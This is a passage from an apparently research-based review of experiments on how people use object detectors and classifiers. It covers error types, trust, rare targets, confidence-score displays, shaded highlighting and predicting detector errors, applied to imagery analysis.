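Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, tested error rates and error types much more systematically as part of its research on tools for nuclear inspectors. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with online workers. Each image showed ten grey letters on a cloudy background. The target was a T with a centred crossbar, and the other letters had off-centre crossbars that made them look a little like an L. Each worker saw 120 images, 60% of them with a T, and clicked "target present" or "target absent" without learning whether the answer was right.

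In four of the experiments, a mock detector put a blue box around the letter it had supposedly identified as a T. It could give a false alarm by boxing an L in an image with no T, or miss a T by leaving it unboxed. It could also make both errors at once by boxing an L when there was a T elsewhere in the image.

Without a detector, workers judged 80.2% of the images correctly and found about 74% of the Ts. An earlier account by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, gives the unaided accuracy as 79%. With a detector that was right only half the time, accuracy was 87%. This is surprising because earlier reviews had found that automated aids less than about 70% reliable tend to hinder their users. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, pointed out that the 70% figure is an average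 across very different tasks and might not apply to searching for targets.

Someone who copied the 50% detector, clicking "present" whenever it drew a box and "absent" otherwise, would have been right 67% of the time. This is because the researchers counted an error when the detector boxed the wrong letter in an image that contained a T, even though "target present" was still the right answer. The table gives the score from copying each detector in this way, alongside people's actual scores. "Master" workers have a qualification from Amazon's online marketplace for consistently good work.

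| Detector's outputs that were correct | Score from copying the detector | Master workers | Other workers, same images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 67% | 87% | |
| 60% | 73% | 88% | |
| 70% | 80% | 91% | 80% to 86% |
| 80% | 87% | 93% | 86% to 89% |
| 90% | 93% | 96% | 91% to 94% |
| 95% | 97% | 97% | |

Master workers scored 20 points higher than the weakest detector did alone, but no higher than the strongest. Ordinary workers did hardly better than if they had copied the detector's answers, even with the 70% detector. They are the fairer comparison with the unaided group, because neither group needed the master qualification. Some of the gain from 80% to 87% may therefore come from better workers rather than from the detector's boxes. Nobody tested the 50% detector with ordinary workers.

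Bartlett and McCarley found similar waste with an aid that was right 93% of the time. People's performance was closest to what the least efficient ways of combining two opinions would achieve, such as tossing a coin at every disagreement. Suppose half the tiles contain aircraft and an analyst with a d′ of 1.5 would be right about 77% of the time alone. Copying the aid would raise that to 93%, but tossing a coin at every disagreement would raise it only to 85%. The best possible use of the aid's yes-or-no answers would give about 94%, and the ideal combination, which needs the full scores, about 95%.

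### Better detectors and the errors that remain

Matzen and colleagues expected people to catch fewer of a detector's errors as the detector improved. The table shows the share of errors that people answered correctly in two of the experiments. In the first, with 208 master workers, each detector made every kind of error equally often. In the second, some detectors made only false alarms and others made only misses.

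| Errors | 70% detector | 80% detector | 90% detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms, mixed with other errors (master workers) | 94% | 97% | 89% |
| Misses, mixed with other errors (master workers) | 66% | 67% | 52% |
| False alarms only (other workers) | 78% | 74% | 64% |
| Misses only (other workers) | 48% | 43% | 37% |

These results suggest a pattern but don't firmly establish it. The master workers caught significantly fewer false alarms with the 95% detector than with the 50% one, but each person with the 95% detector saw only two plain false alarms. The declines in the bottom two rows were not statistically significant. In a later experiment, however, workers were better at catching false alarms with the 80% and 90% detectors than with the 70% one.

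A better detector also leaves fewer errors after human review, even if people catch a smaller share of its mistakes. The 70% detector missed 12 Ts in 120 images without boxing anything else, and the master workers overlooked about four of them. The 90% detector missed four in this way, and the workers overlooked about two. An agency that replaces a 70% detector with a 90% one should therefore expect fewer errors in its reports, but less benefit from each hour its analysts spend reviewing.

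The averages hide large differences between people. With the 70% detector that made only false alarms, five workers accepted all or nearly all of them. With the 90% detector, 11 of roughly 30 did. Most of the others caught nearly every false alarm. A supervisor who saw only the 64% average might retrain everyone, even though the problem was that about a third of the group had stopped looking inside the boxes.

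Workers also estimated the detector's accuracy at the end. Of the 208 master workers, 68 got it right, 98 guessed too low and 42 guessed too high. Among those with the 50% detector, people who overestimated it answered 67% of its errors correctly, compared with 85% for people whose estimates were right. The overestimators checked the boxed letters as well as anyone else, but they did not search the rest of the image. The groups were small, and people may have searched less because they thought the detector was good, or thought it was good because they didn't search and so found few of its misses. An analyst who rarely looks at blank areas could likewise find few misses, keep overestimating the detector and so see little reason to search more.

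### Why misses are harder to catch

A worker had to look at only one letter to catch a false alarm, but had to search up to ten to catch a miss, in an image that gave no sign of anything wrong. Response times suggest that workers also failed to catch the two errors for different reasons. In the experiment that varied the types of error, workers who wrongly accepted a false alarm answered faster than those who rejected it, so they probably hadn't looked properly. Workers who overlooked a miss took about as long as those who found the T, so many of them had probably searched for it without finding it.

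A fair benchmark for misses is therefore 74%, the share of Ts that people found without a detector. The master workers were only slightly below it with the 70% and 80% detectors. The other workers were far below it, at 37% to 48% when every error was a miss, which suggests that the missing boxes discouraged many of them from searching.

Warnings did little to help workers catch the detector's errors. In the last experiment, Matzen and colleagues told some workers that missed Ts were the most worrying kind of error and asked them to look out for these misses. Those workers still found only 30% to 32% of them. Workers warned about errors of every kind found 35% to 41%, and those who were only asked to classify all the images correctly found 20% to 30%. A warning specifically about false alarms did not significantly help workers catch them.

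An instruction that did not mention the detector's misses helped more. Some workers read that correctly identifying the images without a T was the most important part of the task. They spent longer on images with no box and found 51% of the 70% detector's misses, compared with 28% for workers who did not get this instruction. The gap was smaller with the better detectors. Perhaps the instruction worked better because it gave workers something to do, whereas a warning only makes people worry about an error. For an analyst, "confirm that this apron is empty" may work better than "the detector sometimes misses aircraft", although nobody has tested these instructions on analysts.

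The mix of errors may matter too. With a 90% detector whose errors were mostly false alarms, workers caught 89% of the false alarms and 44% of the misses. When its errors were mostly misses, they caught 50% of the false alarms and 26% of the misses. Only the difference for false alarms was statistically significant, but Matzen and colleagues suggested that obvious errors keep people alert to the others.

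### Experts and novices

Anyone can recognise a T, so the letter task is a poor test of expertise. Gastelum and colleagues therefore used real photographs and asked people to find hyperboloid cooling towers, the curved concrete towers at many power stations. Other photographs showed windmills, smokestacks or plumes of steam. Online workers served as novices, and a small number of nuclear fuel specialists from Sandia served as experts. Both groups did the task without a detector and with one that was right 80% of the time.

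Correct outputs helped both groups, but helped the novices more. Wrong outputs made the novices less accurate than they were with no detector, but did not reduce the experts' accuracy. This is probably because an expert can see at once that the boxed object is a smokestack, while a novice who isn't sure defers to the detector. *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, the project's final report by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, found that novices relied on the detector more than experts did on the hardest images. That is often sensible, because a novice who would otherwise be guessing does better to follow a detector that is right four times in five.

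The result for experts is weaker than it looks, because a small group can easily fail to show a real effect. The experts were also more accurate when the detector correctly left an image blank, so they paid some attention to blanks. If correct blanks reassured them, wrong ones should have misled them at least occasionally.

Other professionals have been less resistant. In one test, 115 airport security screeners examined realistic X-ray images, and an explosives detector sometimes marked the wrong part of an image that contained a gun or a knife. The screeners missed more knives when it did. A false flag on a fuel truck might similarly draw an analyst's attention away from an unflagged aircraft nearby.

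An analyst's expertise also varies with the object and the type of image. Gastelum and colleagues expected nuclear inspectors to behave more like novices when assessing unfamiliar equipment, and they recommended different models for users with different experience. An analyst who has spent ten years studying optical images of fighter aircraft may still be a novice at judging a detection of a helicopter in a radar image.

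### Whether to accept more false alarms

Based on the letter and tower experiments, Gastelum and colleagues advised developers to lower detection thresholds, so that detectors miss less but raise more false alarms. People catch false alarms more easily than misses, and a missed nuclear facility is usually worse than an unnecessary check. An inspector who is unsure about a flag can also ask a colleague, but has no flag to prompt that question when the detector misses something.

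A common objection to a detector that raises many false alarms is that people stop heeding it. *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Target Recognition System* (Knocton, 2020), a thesis on finding underwater mines, explains that designers typically set such systems to avoid misses, and that the resulting false alarms tend to lower trust and reliance.

Canadian researchers tested part of this objection with 50 psychology students, who each looked for mines in 340 sonar images of the seabed. The students gave a first impression, saw advice from an automated aid and from a supposed human teammate whose answers the researchers had programmed, and then gave a final answer. The aid had two versions, each wrong on about 31% of the images. One made false alarms on 25% of the images and misses on 5.6%, and the other did the reverse.

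Trust in the aid fell during the session in both groups, and the false-alarm rate made no measurable difference. This weakens one argument against Gastelum and colleagues' advice but does not remove it. With about 25 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The researchers reported how much students trusted the aid but not how often they followed it. Students also got no feedback during the main task, so those who accepted a rock as a mine never learned that it was a false alarm. And they knew that the aid compared objects with a database of mine features, which may have led them to excuse its errors, as the explanations did in the soldier experiments.

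The false-alarm rate did affect the students' self-confidence, which rose over the session only in the group whose aid made few false alarms and many misses. This group also trusted their teammate more than the other group did. The researchers suggested that these students had noticed mines the aid missed and credited themselves and their teammate. If people weigh trust against self-confidence, they could come to rely less on a detector that often misses targets, even without a larger fall in trust.

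A stronger objection to the advice is that targets were common in the experiments, but most ground that analysts search is empty. Letter images contained a target 60% of the time, and at least a quarter of the sonar images must have contained a mine. The table shows what happens when the detector from the earlier airfield and desert example moves from its middle threshold to its loose one, assuming each flag takes 20 seconds to check.

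| | Extra aircraft flagged | Extra false alarms | Extra checking time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airfield, 1,000 tiles | 24 | 56 | 27 minutes |
| Desert, 100,000 tiles | 8 | 7,992 | 44 hours |

The advice is clearly good on the airfield. In the desert, following it would take more than a working week to find eight more aircraft, and the analyst would probably stop checking carefully long before the end. False alarms can also interfere with other work. Matzen and colleagues cited an experiment by Dixon and colleagues in which people did a tracking task while an automated system watched for faults. They did worse with a system prone to false alarms than with one prone to misses, because they had to stop and evaluate every alert.

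### Badly placed, false and missing boxes

False alarms and misses lowered trust when people could see them. In *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?*, de Witte, Strafforello and van Gemert (2024) asked online workers to count fish and other sea creatures in 30 photographs. Some saw boxes shifted sideways, up or down until their IoU with the correct boxes was only 0.5. Others saw twice as many boxes as there should have been, or half as many. About 36 people saw each kind of marking.

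| Marks on the photographs | Average error in the count | Seconds per photograph | Trust, out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.7 | 18.6 | |
| Accurate boxes | 1.5 | 17.0 | 63.7 |
| Shifted boxes | 1.3 | 29.7 | 62.5 |
| Half of the boxes false | 2.5 | 21.9 | 28.8 |
| Half of the boxes missing | 2.2 | 17.9 | 23.9 |
| Accurate dots | 0.7 | 15.8 | 57.7 |
| Shifted dots | 1.5 | 18.5 | 63.7 |

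Shifting the boxes made no significant difference to accuracy or trust, but people took about 12 seconds longer. An analyst would probably still count aircraft correctly, though more slowly, with boxes that fail a strict overlap rule. De Witte and colleagues concluded that developers of detectors for human users should prioritize precision and recall over exact box positions.

Trust fell by more than half when boxes were false or missing, yet people still counted more accurately with the faulty detector than without one. False and missing boxes lowered trust by similar amounts, which fits the sonar result, although trust fell much further here. Trust probably depends on the errors people notice rather than on all the errors a detector makes, and a box around empty water can be more obviously wrong than a box around a shadow on a sonar image.

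Replacing the boxes with a dot at the centre of each creature halved the counting error. De Witte and colleagues suggested that overlapping boxes form new shapes that people mistake for extra boxes. Dots might therefore help an analyst count fighters parked wingtip to wingtip, though they would help less with judging an aircraft's size or outline.

### Errors on familiar and unfamiliar objects

A detector can confuse two things it knows, such as a fighter and a trainer, or it can put a familiar label on something it has never seen. The US Air Force Research Laboratory compared these errors in an experiment on labeling cats and dogs, which Harris, Capiola and colleagues reported in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*. In each of five rounds, 130 online workers had 18 seconds to correct the labels on 15 pictures. Five labels were wrong in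 every round, and all five had a yellow border to show the mock model's low confidence. Some workers saw mistakes only on cats and dogs, while the others saw them only on squirrels and other small mammals that the model supposedly had no training on.

Workers in the squirrel group rated their understanding of the model higher than the other group did, at 3.18 out of 5 compared with 2.85. They corrected errors about half a second faster, but they corrected fewer of them, 4.25 out of 5 compared with 4.57. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought the model performed or how willing they were to rely on it.

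Harris and colleagues suggested that the squirrel group might have become complacent because the model correctly marked all its errors on the unfamiliar animals, but they noted that the difference was small and might be due to chance. The other group's model marked all its errors too, so the marking alone can't explain the difference. Knowing why the model failed may have contributed, as it seems to have in the soldier experiments. An analyst who understands why a detector labels wind turbines as aircraft may readily forgive those errors but still have trouble catching them.

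Yellow borders marked all the errors and none of the correct labels, so workers needed to check only the five pictures with borders. Some realised this but still didn't trust the borders. One wrote, "I ended up checking all the pictures anyway". Checking all 15 pictures in the 18 seconds allowed left 1.2 seconds for each.

### When targets are rare

When a detector is accurate, its mistakes are rare, and people are poor at finding rare targets even without a detector. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Speed, Wheeler and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Human Performance*, studied it at Sandia with the same letter task. Each person searched 1,000 images in about two hours. Depending on the condition, a T appeared in 500 images, 100 images, 10 images, or only the last one.

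Detection rates followed the pattern expected from earlier research, in which people found fewer than 27% of targets that appeared in only 0.078% of images, or about one in 1,300. Targets are rarer still in the desert example, where about one blank tile in 10,000 contains a missed aircraft.

Part of this effect is reasonable, since an ideal observer also demands more evidence when aircraft are rare, unless a miss would be very serious. Warnings had a weak effect in the letter experiments, so telling analysts to be more vigilant is unlikely to solve the problem.

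Speed and colleagues then tried a more realistic task, in which people watched videos of alarms on a simulated security fence and had to tell attackers from birds, animals and bad weather. The 12 participants came from Sandia's general staff because the researchers could not recruit the security professionals they had hoped to test. The attackers were also too easy to spot. People still became more willing to say "no threat" as attacks became rarer, which would worry a supervisor whose analysts see almost nothing but false alarms.

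### From volunteers to working analysts

Workers in the Sandia letter experiments received a flat two dollars. In the experiment without a detector, the researchers excluded 21 of the 58 workers for poor performance, and many of those had clearly been clicking at random. Matzen and colleagues warned that people doing a task with serious consequences would probably behave differently. It is hard to say how, because an analyst whose report will reach a commander has more reason to check each flag but may also have a deadline and several hundred more images to open.

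Mock detectors' errors also follow a different pattern from those of real detectors. Matzen and colleagues matched their images so that the letters the detector got wrong were no harder than those it got right. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of an error, but real detectors tend to fail on small, blurred or half-hidden objects, which are hard for people too. Analysts may therefore catch fewer of a detector's misses than the letter experiments suggest, though perhaps more of the false alarms that come from clutter.

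The advice to accept more false alarms depends on people being able to tell whether a detection is correct by looking at it closely. In the letter task, a worker who looks inside the box can see whether the crossbar is centred. With imagery, a close look is often not enough. An analyst who zooms in on a blurred radar return may still not know whether it is a helicopter, and the novices in the cooling-tower task had trouble with false alarms for much the same reason.

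None of these experiments followed anyone for months. The longest sessions lasted about two hours, and the letter task had only 120 images. Over months, an analyst could learn from later images and colleagues' corrections that a detector fails on snow, and start checking its flags on snowy images first. The analyst could also see a thousand correct flags in a row and stop checking. Matzen and colleagues could not even tell whether catching one error made people more careful with the next few images, because each worker saw the images in a different random order.

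## Experiments on showing confidence scores and reference images

Most of the mock detectors in those experiments gave a plain answer, such as a box or the word "present". Real detectors also attach a confidence score to each flag, which software can show as a number, a colour or a tint on the image. The software can also show reference images of known examples for the analyst to compare with the object. Such displays might make people trust a detector more, or they might help people judge which of its answers are right. Analysts need the second effect, because trusting a detector more without it means accepting more errors.

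### Percentages, colours and bar charts

Ingram and colleagues tested three ways of showing a classifier's confidence score in an experiment with 74 people and 160 images. One display colored the classifier's label red, yellow or green, another showed a percentage with the label, and the third was a bar chart of the five most likely labels. In a fourth block of images, people saw the label alone. The researchers picked the images so that the classifier, an older network called AlexNet, labeled exactly half of them correctly.

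| Classifier's label | Image | Trust, out of 100 | Labels accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Clear | 72 | 87% |
| Right | Cropped and blurred | 51 | 60% |
| Wrong | Cropped and blurred | 36 | 31% |
| Wrong | Clear | 24 | 7% |

People accepted or rejected the label correctly about 90% of the time on clear images, but only about 64% of the time on blurred ones. The confidence display didn't help, even though accuracy on blurred images left plenty of room for improvement.

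| Display | Trust, out of 100 | Labels accepted | Seconds per image | People who liked it best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label alone | 44.7 | 46% | 16.4 | 7% |
| Colour | 45.6 | 45% | 17.1 | 17% |
| Percentage | 47.5 | 46% | 18.2 | 26% |
| Bar chart | 45.3 | 47% | 19.2 | 50% |

The differences in trust were not statistically significant. Ingram and colleagues had hoped that the displays would raise trust, but higher trust in all the labels would have been a bad result for a classifier that is wrong half the time. A better measure of success is the gap between how often people accept right labels and how often they accept wrong ones. The displays did not widen this gap for clear or blurred images.

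People spent nearly three seconds longer on each image with the bar chart than with the label alone, but half of them chose the bar chart as their favourite. They rated their workload about the same for all four displays. An agency that chose a display based on its analysts' preferences could therefore end up with the slowest one and no gain in accuracy.

It isn't clear why the scores didn't help. Ingram and colleagues suggested that people may have found the formats hard to read, or may not have needed help with everyday objects. The scores may also have carried little information. The researchers did not report how well AlexNet's scores separated its right labels from its wrong ones, and if both kinds had similar scores, no way of displaying the scores could have helped.

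People who scored higher on a questionnaire about their general trust in machines accepted slightly more of the correct labels, but no more of the incorrect ones.

### Stated confidence on simulated radar images

*The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust* (Spain, 2009) reports a cleaner test, using confidence scores that were accurate by design. Spain asked 115 students to look for enemy soldiers and vehicles in simulated radar images, each shown for one second, and analysed the results of 106 students. For most students, an aid then stated that a target could be present and gave its confidence as 25%, 50% or 75%. It gave no advice on a quarter of the images, and a control group worked without it throughout. Students then answered "present" or "absent", rated their trust in the aid's advice from 1 to 5, and learned whether they had been right.

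Each of the aid's three confidence ratings exactly matched how often a target was present, so 75% of the images rated at 75% contained one.

| Aid's stated confidence | Students who answered "present" | Empty images reported as targets | Trust, out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 36% | 36% | 2.49 |
| 50% | 54% | 48% | 2.57 |
| 75% | 75% | 63% | 3.07 |

Students answered "present" about as often as the stated confidence suggested. Spain treated an exact match as the ideal, but matching doesn't maximize correct answers. When the aid is 75% confident, someone who can see nothing useful in the images would be right 75% of the time by always answering "present", but only 62.5% of the time by answering "present" to a random three-quarters of them. Following a detector at random to match its accuracy loses correct answers for the same reason.

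The figures in the table imply that students were right about 69% of the time at the 75% rating, 56% at the 50% rating and 57% at the 25% rating, an average of about 61%. A student who ignored the images and went by the rating, tossing a coin at 50%, would have averaged 67%. The control group's results work out to about 56%. The aid therefore seems to have improved decisions, though by less than half as much as it could have.

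Spain was more pessimistic, because the aided students were no more sensitive than the control group (a d′ of 0.29 against 0.31) and raised more false alarms as the stated confidence rose. But those d′ figures appear to be averages of values that Spain calculated separately for each confidence rating. Images with the same rating come with the same advice, so the advice can't help students tell them apart. It helps by showing when targets are common and when they are rare. The false alarms are partly a sign that students used the advice properly, since an ideal observer also requires less evidence to report a target when one is likely.

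The trust ratings point to a problem with the display, because students seem to have read a low confidence score as a sign of a poor aid. They trusted the aid least when it showed 25% confidence, and many commented that they thought it was wrong at 25% and 50%. But a score of 25% is as informative as one of 75%, because each gives three-to-one odds, the first against a target and the second in favour. An analyst could make the same mistake with a box that scores 0.25 and conclude that the detector is unreliable in that area, when the score means the object is probably not an aircraft.

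Spain suggested rewording low ratings so that the aid would report 75% confidence that no target was present. He warned that people often misread negative statements, and he did not test the new wording.

### Reputation and image quality

The aided students all used identical aids, but half read that theirs was a state-of-the-art system in use in military operations, while the other half read that theirs came from a small technical college and had performed poorly in tests. Before the task, students rated their trust in the supposedly state-of-the-art aid at 4.8 out of 7 and in the supposedly poor one at 3.6. After they used the aids, the ratings were 3.3 and 2.8, so experience lowered trust in both and narrowed the gap.

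The label also affected decisions. Students answered "present" 58% of the time with the expert's advice and 52% with the novice's. They reported targets in 51% of empty images with the expert and 45% with the novice. A supplier's reputation could sway analysts in the same way, even when the score on the screen is better information.

The expert's advice influenced students more when the images were noisy. When the supposed expert was 75% confident about a noisy image, students answered "present" 82% of the time. Spain counted this as complying too much, though it brought them closer to the best strategy, which was to answer "present" unless the image gave them good reason not to. At the 50% rating they answered "present" 64% of the time, which is harder to defend because that rating gave them no reason to favor either answer.

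### Points, pay and the cost of a miss

In Spain's experiment, students gained a point for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer, so a miss was as bad as a false alarm. If a miss had been four times as bad, students with nothing else to go on should have reported a target even at the 25% rating. Analysts therefore need to know how bad each error would be, as well as the confidence score, to decide whether to report a target.

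Spain acknowledged that losing a point is nothing like a soldier's decision about whether to engage a target. Ingram and colleagues paid participants £6 an hour regardless of accuracy. The students in Dzindolet and colleagues' study could gain or lose cafeteria coupons, yet most still bet on their own answers over those of a more accurate detector. Higher stakes would presumably make people study the scores more closely, but might also make them rely more on their own eyes, which would be a mistake when the detector is good and the image is blurred.

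### Shading the image instead of drawing boxes

The students in Spain's experiment saw the aid's score after the image had disappeared, so it could not guide their search. A score shown during the search can guide where people look. Kneusel and Mozer (2016), in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, replaced boxes with a red tint that grows stronger as the detector's score rises. In three of their seven experiments, online workers looked for McDonald's restaurants in satellite images of American towns.

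A neural network scored every small square of the image for its chance of containing part of a restaurant. The software smoothed these scores into a map that set how strongly each point of the greyscale image was tinted red. Brightness stayed the same, so roofs and car parks remained visible under the tint. Comparison images instead had red boxes around every place where the smoothed score was above 0.5. There were six boxes per image on average and never more than one restaurant, so at least five out of six boxes were wrong.

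In the first of these experiments, 84 people clicked on each image until they found the restaurant. Those who used both kinds of marking took 5.2 seconds with the tint and 7.4 seconds with boxes. People made an average of 3.6 wrong clicks per image with the tint, 6.1 with boxes and 7.6 with no marking.

The next two experiments, with 90 people each, were closer to an analyst's work because a third of the images contained no restaurant. In one, a buzzer sounded after each wrong click, and people could then try again or give up. In the other, they gave a single answer.

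| | No marking | Boxes | Red tint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restaurants found, several tries | 44% | 63% | 71% |
| Seconds before giving up on an image with no restaurant | 9.4 | 9.6 | 11.3 |
| Restaurants found, single answer | 18% | 29% | 34% |
| Sensitivity (d′), single answer | 1.90 | 2.49 | 2.70 |

The network alone had a d′ of about 2.0 to 2.2, so people with either kind of marking beat both the network and unaided people. If the network's errors were independent of unaided people's, the best possible combination of the two would have a d′ of roughly 2.7 to 2.9, and the tint came close to that. This is much better than the result in Bartlett and McCarley, whose participants combined their own judgment with the aid's in about the least efficient way. The comparison is rough, because Kneusel and Mozer had to assume that each image consisted of 100 independent patches to calculate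 d′.

The tint's advantage over boxes is less certain than its advantage over no marking. In the single-answer experiment, people found significantly more restaurants with the tint, but the difference in d′ was of borderline statistical significance. Both kinds of marking also made people more likely to report a restaurant that wasn't there. With the tint, people took about two seconds longer to decide that an image was empty, which would add up for an analyst whose images are nearly all empty.

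### Faint objects below the threshold

The most useful result for imagery analysts is that a tint helped people find restaurants that scored too low to get a box. About a quarter of the restaurants scored below 0.5, and people found no more of these with boxes on the screen than with no marking at all. The tint presumably helped because a restaurant that scores 0.4 still turns faintly pink. An ordinary detector display leaves an aircraft that scores 0.47 unmarked, just like bare tarmac, while a tint would show some of the difference.

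People missed no more of the low-scoring restaurants with boxes than they would have unaided. Kneusel and Mozer had expected boxes to increase misses, because of earlier work with radiologists. They cited an experiment in which software that marked the wrong place on a medical image led to twice as many missed targets as software that marked nothing. The buzzer may explain the different result, because it alerted people to a wrong box and gave them a reason to keep looking elsewhere.

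Shading also helped when the classifier was very weak. In four experiments, people looked for the digit 2 in a grid of handwritten digits, and a simulated classifier made likely 2s darker and other digits paler. When there were ten 2s among 100 digits, 25 people had found 54% of them halfway through the time allowed with a classifier whose d′ was 0.75, and 49% with no shading. Kneusel and Mozer advised caution about this comparison because they had tried several ways of analysing the data. In a separate experiment with 41 people, graded shading worked better than two-level shading from the same weak classifiers, by a small to medium margin.

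Random shading did not help, and in a task with an unknown number of targets it seemed to make people perform slightly worse. Good shading reduced misses in that task without making people slower to decide that a grid was empty.

All of these people were online workers, most of them new to satellite images, and Kneusel and Mozer left open how much experts would gain. They cited some encouraging evidence from medicine, where readers of scans who could check the software's suspicion rating for a particular spot discriminated better than readers with ordinary markings. An analyst with a precise detector might gain less from a tint than the online workers did. Most of the workers' boxes were wrong, so the tint helped by showing which ones to try first, but ranking boxes is less useful when 19 out of 20 are correct.

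### Whether bad calibration explains the failures

Overconfident scores are common, but they probably don't fully explain why some confidence displays fail to help. In Spain's study, the aid's confidence matched the target rate exactly, and students still did worse than they would have done by following the aid.

*Evaluating the Impact of Algorithm Confidence Ratings on Human Decision Making*, a 2021 study by Jones, Trumbo and colleagues at Sandia, compared accurate and inaccurate confidence scores. People did a visual search task with one of five kinds of model: one with appropriate confidence scores, or one whose scores were too high, too low, random or absent. Random scores probably made people less accurate. The other three kinds of score were probably better than no score for keeping accuracy up over time, but appropriate scores did not seem to help any more than scores that were too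 high or too low.

This makes sense if people use scores mainly to rank flags. Suppose three flags have 80%, 60% and 40% chances of being right, and an overconfident detector scores them at 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90. The scores are far too high, but their order is correct, so the analyst can still tell which flag is most likely to be right and which is most likely to be a false alarm. Random scores destroy the order, just as random shading did in the digit task. Someone who sees a detector's scores often enough can also learn to treat its 0.90 as doubtful.

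Calibration matters much more when an analyst accepts flags without looking at them. Under the assumptions used earlier, a flag needs more than an 80% chance of being right to go into a report unchecked. An analyst who took the three scores at face value would accept all three flags, although none of them is actually that likely to be right. The Sandia result therefore doesn't justify tolerating overconfident scores if an agency's software or analysts use a fixed cut-off.

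Calibration also seems to affect trust. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Alarcon, Jessup and colleagues (2024) had 130 online participants monitor a model that sorted images. For some, the model was highly confident whether it was right or wrong, and for others its confidence was calibrated. Harris and colleagues, summarizing earlier work on such models, noted that accuracy matters most for trust, but that accurate confidence leads to higher trust when a model starts to perform badly. This is reasonable, because a model is more useful if its confidence is low when it is wrong. A related experiment published in 2025 varied both accuracy and confidence, and found that the effect of accuracy on people's opinions of the model depended on its confidence.

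Discovering that confidence scores are wrong can make people perform worse. In another experiment, people who saw an AI system's confidence and got feedback on its performance were better at noticing when the two didn't match. They then withheld their trust, rejected its suggestions and did worse at the joint task. People without this information couldn't spot the mismatch, so they ignored some good advice and followed some bad advice. The mismatch didn't justify the first group's rejection of the suggestions. An analyst who finds that flags scored at 0.9 are right only 70% of the time should read 0.9 as 70%, which is still a good reason to look at the flag.

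### Suggested identities and reference images

An analyst given a confidence score must still work out what the object is. Zelnio and Fendley, in a paper for NATO, tested aids that suggested an identification. Their 30 participants identified military vehicles in optical, infrared and radar images, either unaided or with one of four kinds of aid. Participants most trusted the aid that offered a single suggestion with reference images, rating their trust at 4.02 out of 5, and were right 80.7% of the time when using it. With two suggestions and no reference images, they were right 86.5% of the time but trusted the aid less.

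The most trusted aid therefore did not produce the best results. The two aids differed in both the number of suggestions and whether they included images, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered, and a gap of about six points among 30 people is fairly small. Still, the result shows why a developer shouldn't choose a display by its trust ratings.

A rating of 4.02 also does not show that trust was well calibrated, because that depends on how often the aid's suggestions were right. If single suggestions were right 95% of the time, people who scored 80.7% were overruling the aid far too often and should have trusted it more. If single suggestions were right 70% of the time, those people were correcting many of the aid's mistakes, and more trust would have lowered their scores.

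One possible explanation for the result is anchoring, in which the first answer people see biases their own judgment towards it. An analyst who sees one suggested vehicle and a picture of it may look for similarities and find them, because most tanks have a turret, a gun and two tracks. An analyst who sees two suggestions has to compare them and look for the features that differ.

On optical images, participants mostly used the aid to confirm what they already thought, while on radar images they relied on it. Relying on the aid is sensible for people who read radar images poorly, but it leaves them unable to catch its errors. Using the aid for confirmation is risky in a less obvious way, because an analyst who has decided that a vehicle is a tank will feel more certain when the aid also labels it a tank, even though both may have misidentified the same decoy.

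In *Decision Aiding to Overcome Biases in Object Identification*, Fendley and Narayanan (2012) looked for the mental shortcuts that people use when they identify objects under time pressure, and found that an aid designed to counter the resulting biases improved their decisions. According to Wright State University, an aid that Fendley designed for intelligence analysts included an "image bank" with several views of each target, a marking procedure that helped analysts avoid overlooking objects, and a message board that listed what others had recently spotted in the area.

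The three parts address different errors. The image bank helps analysts identify objects they have found but can't name, and the marking procedure draws their attention to objects they might otherwise never look at. The message board provides something like a base rate, since a launcher is more likely where someone saw one yesterday. It could also anchor analysts, so that a colleague's report leads them to see launchers in blurred shapes.

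### When to show the detector's answer

Hiding the detector's answer until the analyst has recorded a view can prevent anchoring, but it can also give up most of the detector's possible benefit. Kneusel and Mozer described a test of this in radiology. Radiologists did worse when marks appeared together with the image, mainly because they missed more of the unmarked targets. Marks that appeared only after the first reading made little difference. Dzindolet and colleagues' students similarly stuck to their answers once they had recorded them.

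The best time to show the detector's scores probably depends on how well the analyst can read the image. On a sharp optical image of an airfield, an analyst's first reading is good evidence, worth recording before the detector's answer can influence it. On a noisy radar image, the first reading may be little better than a guess, and an analyst who has committed to it may then defend it against a better answer. In that case it makes more sense to show the scores from the start, preferably as a tint or a ranked list that includes the places where the detector is unsure.

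## Estimating the competence of analysts and detectors

To decide when to show the detector's scores, or whose answer to follow, an agency needs to know how well the analyst and the detector each read a given kind of image. A competence estimate is the estimated chance that the analyst or the detector, taken separately, will be right on a given case. Software can produce an estimate for each of the detector's flags, while the estimate for an analyst usually comes from test images with known answers.

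### Predicting when a detector is right

A detector's confidence score is a rough estimate of its competence, but if it flags both an aircraft and a fuel truck as aircraft with a score of 0.9, rescaling the scores can't separate them. A second network can sometimes tell them apart. Engineers run the first network on labelled images and record which of its answers are right. The second network takes the first network's features for each image and learns to output 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On new images it gives a number in between, perhaps 0.95 for the aircraft and 0.3 for the truck. This changes the order of the flags, so it can show an analyst which to check first.

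Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, used this method at HRL Laboratories, a research company in California. Their classifier's ordinary scores overlapped heavily for right and wrong labels, but the second network's scores were mostly near 1 for right labels and near 0 for wrong ones.

Such predictors don't always work well. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, trained a decision tree to predict the errors of a model that estimates people's incomes, and the tree was only 66% accurate. This may be partly because the tree learned from the model's own training data, on which the model was right 90% of the time, compared with 80% on new data. Engineers building an error predictor for a detector should probably use errors from images that the detector did not train on.

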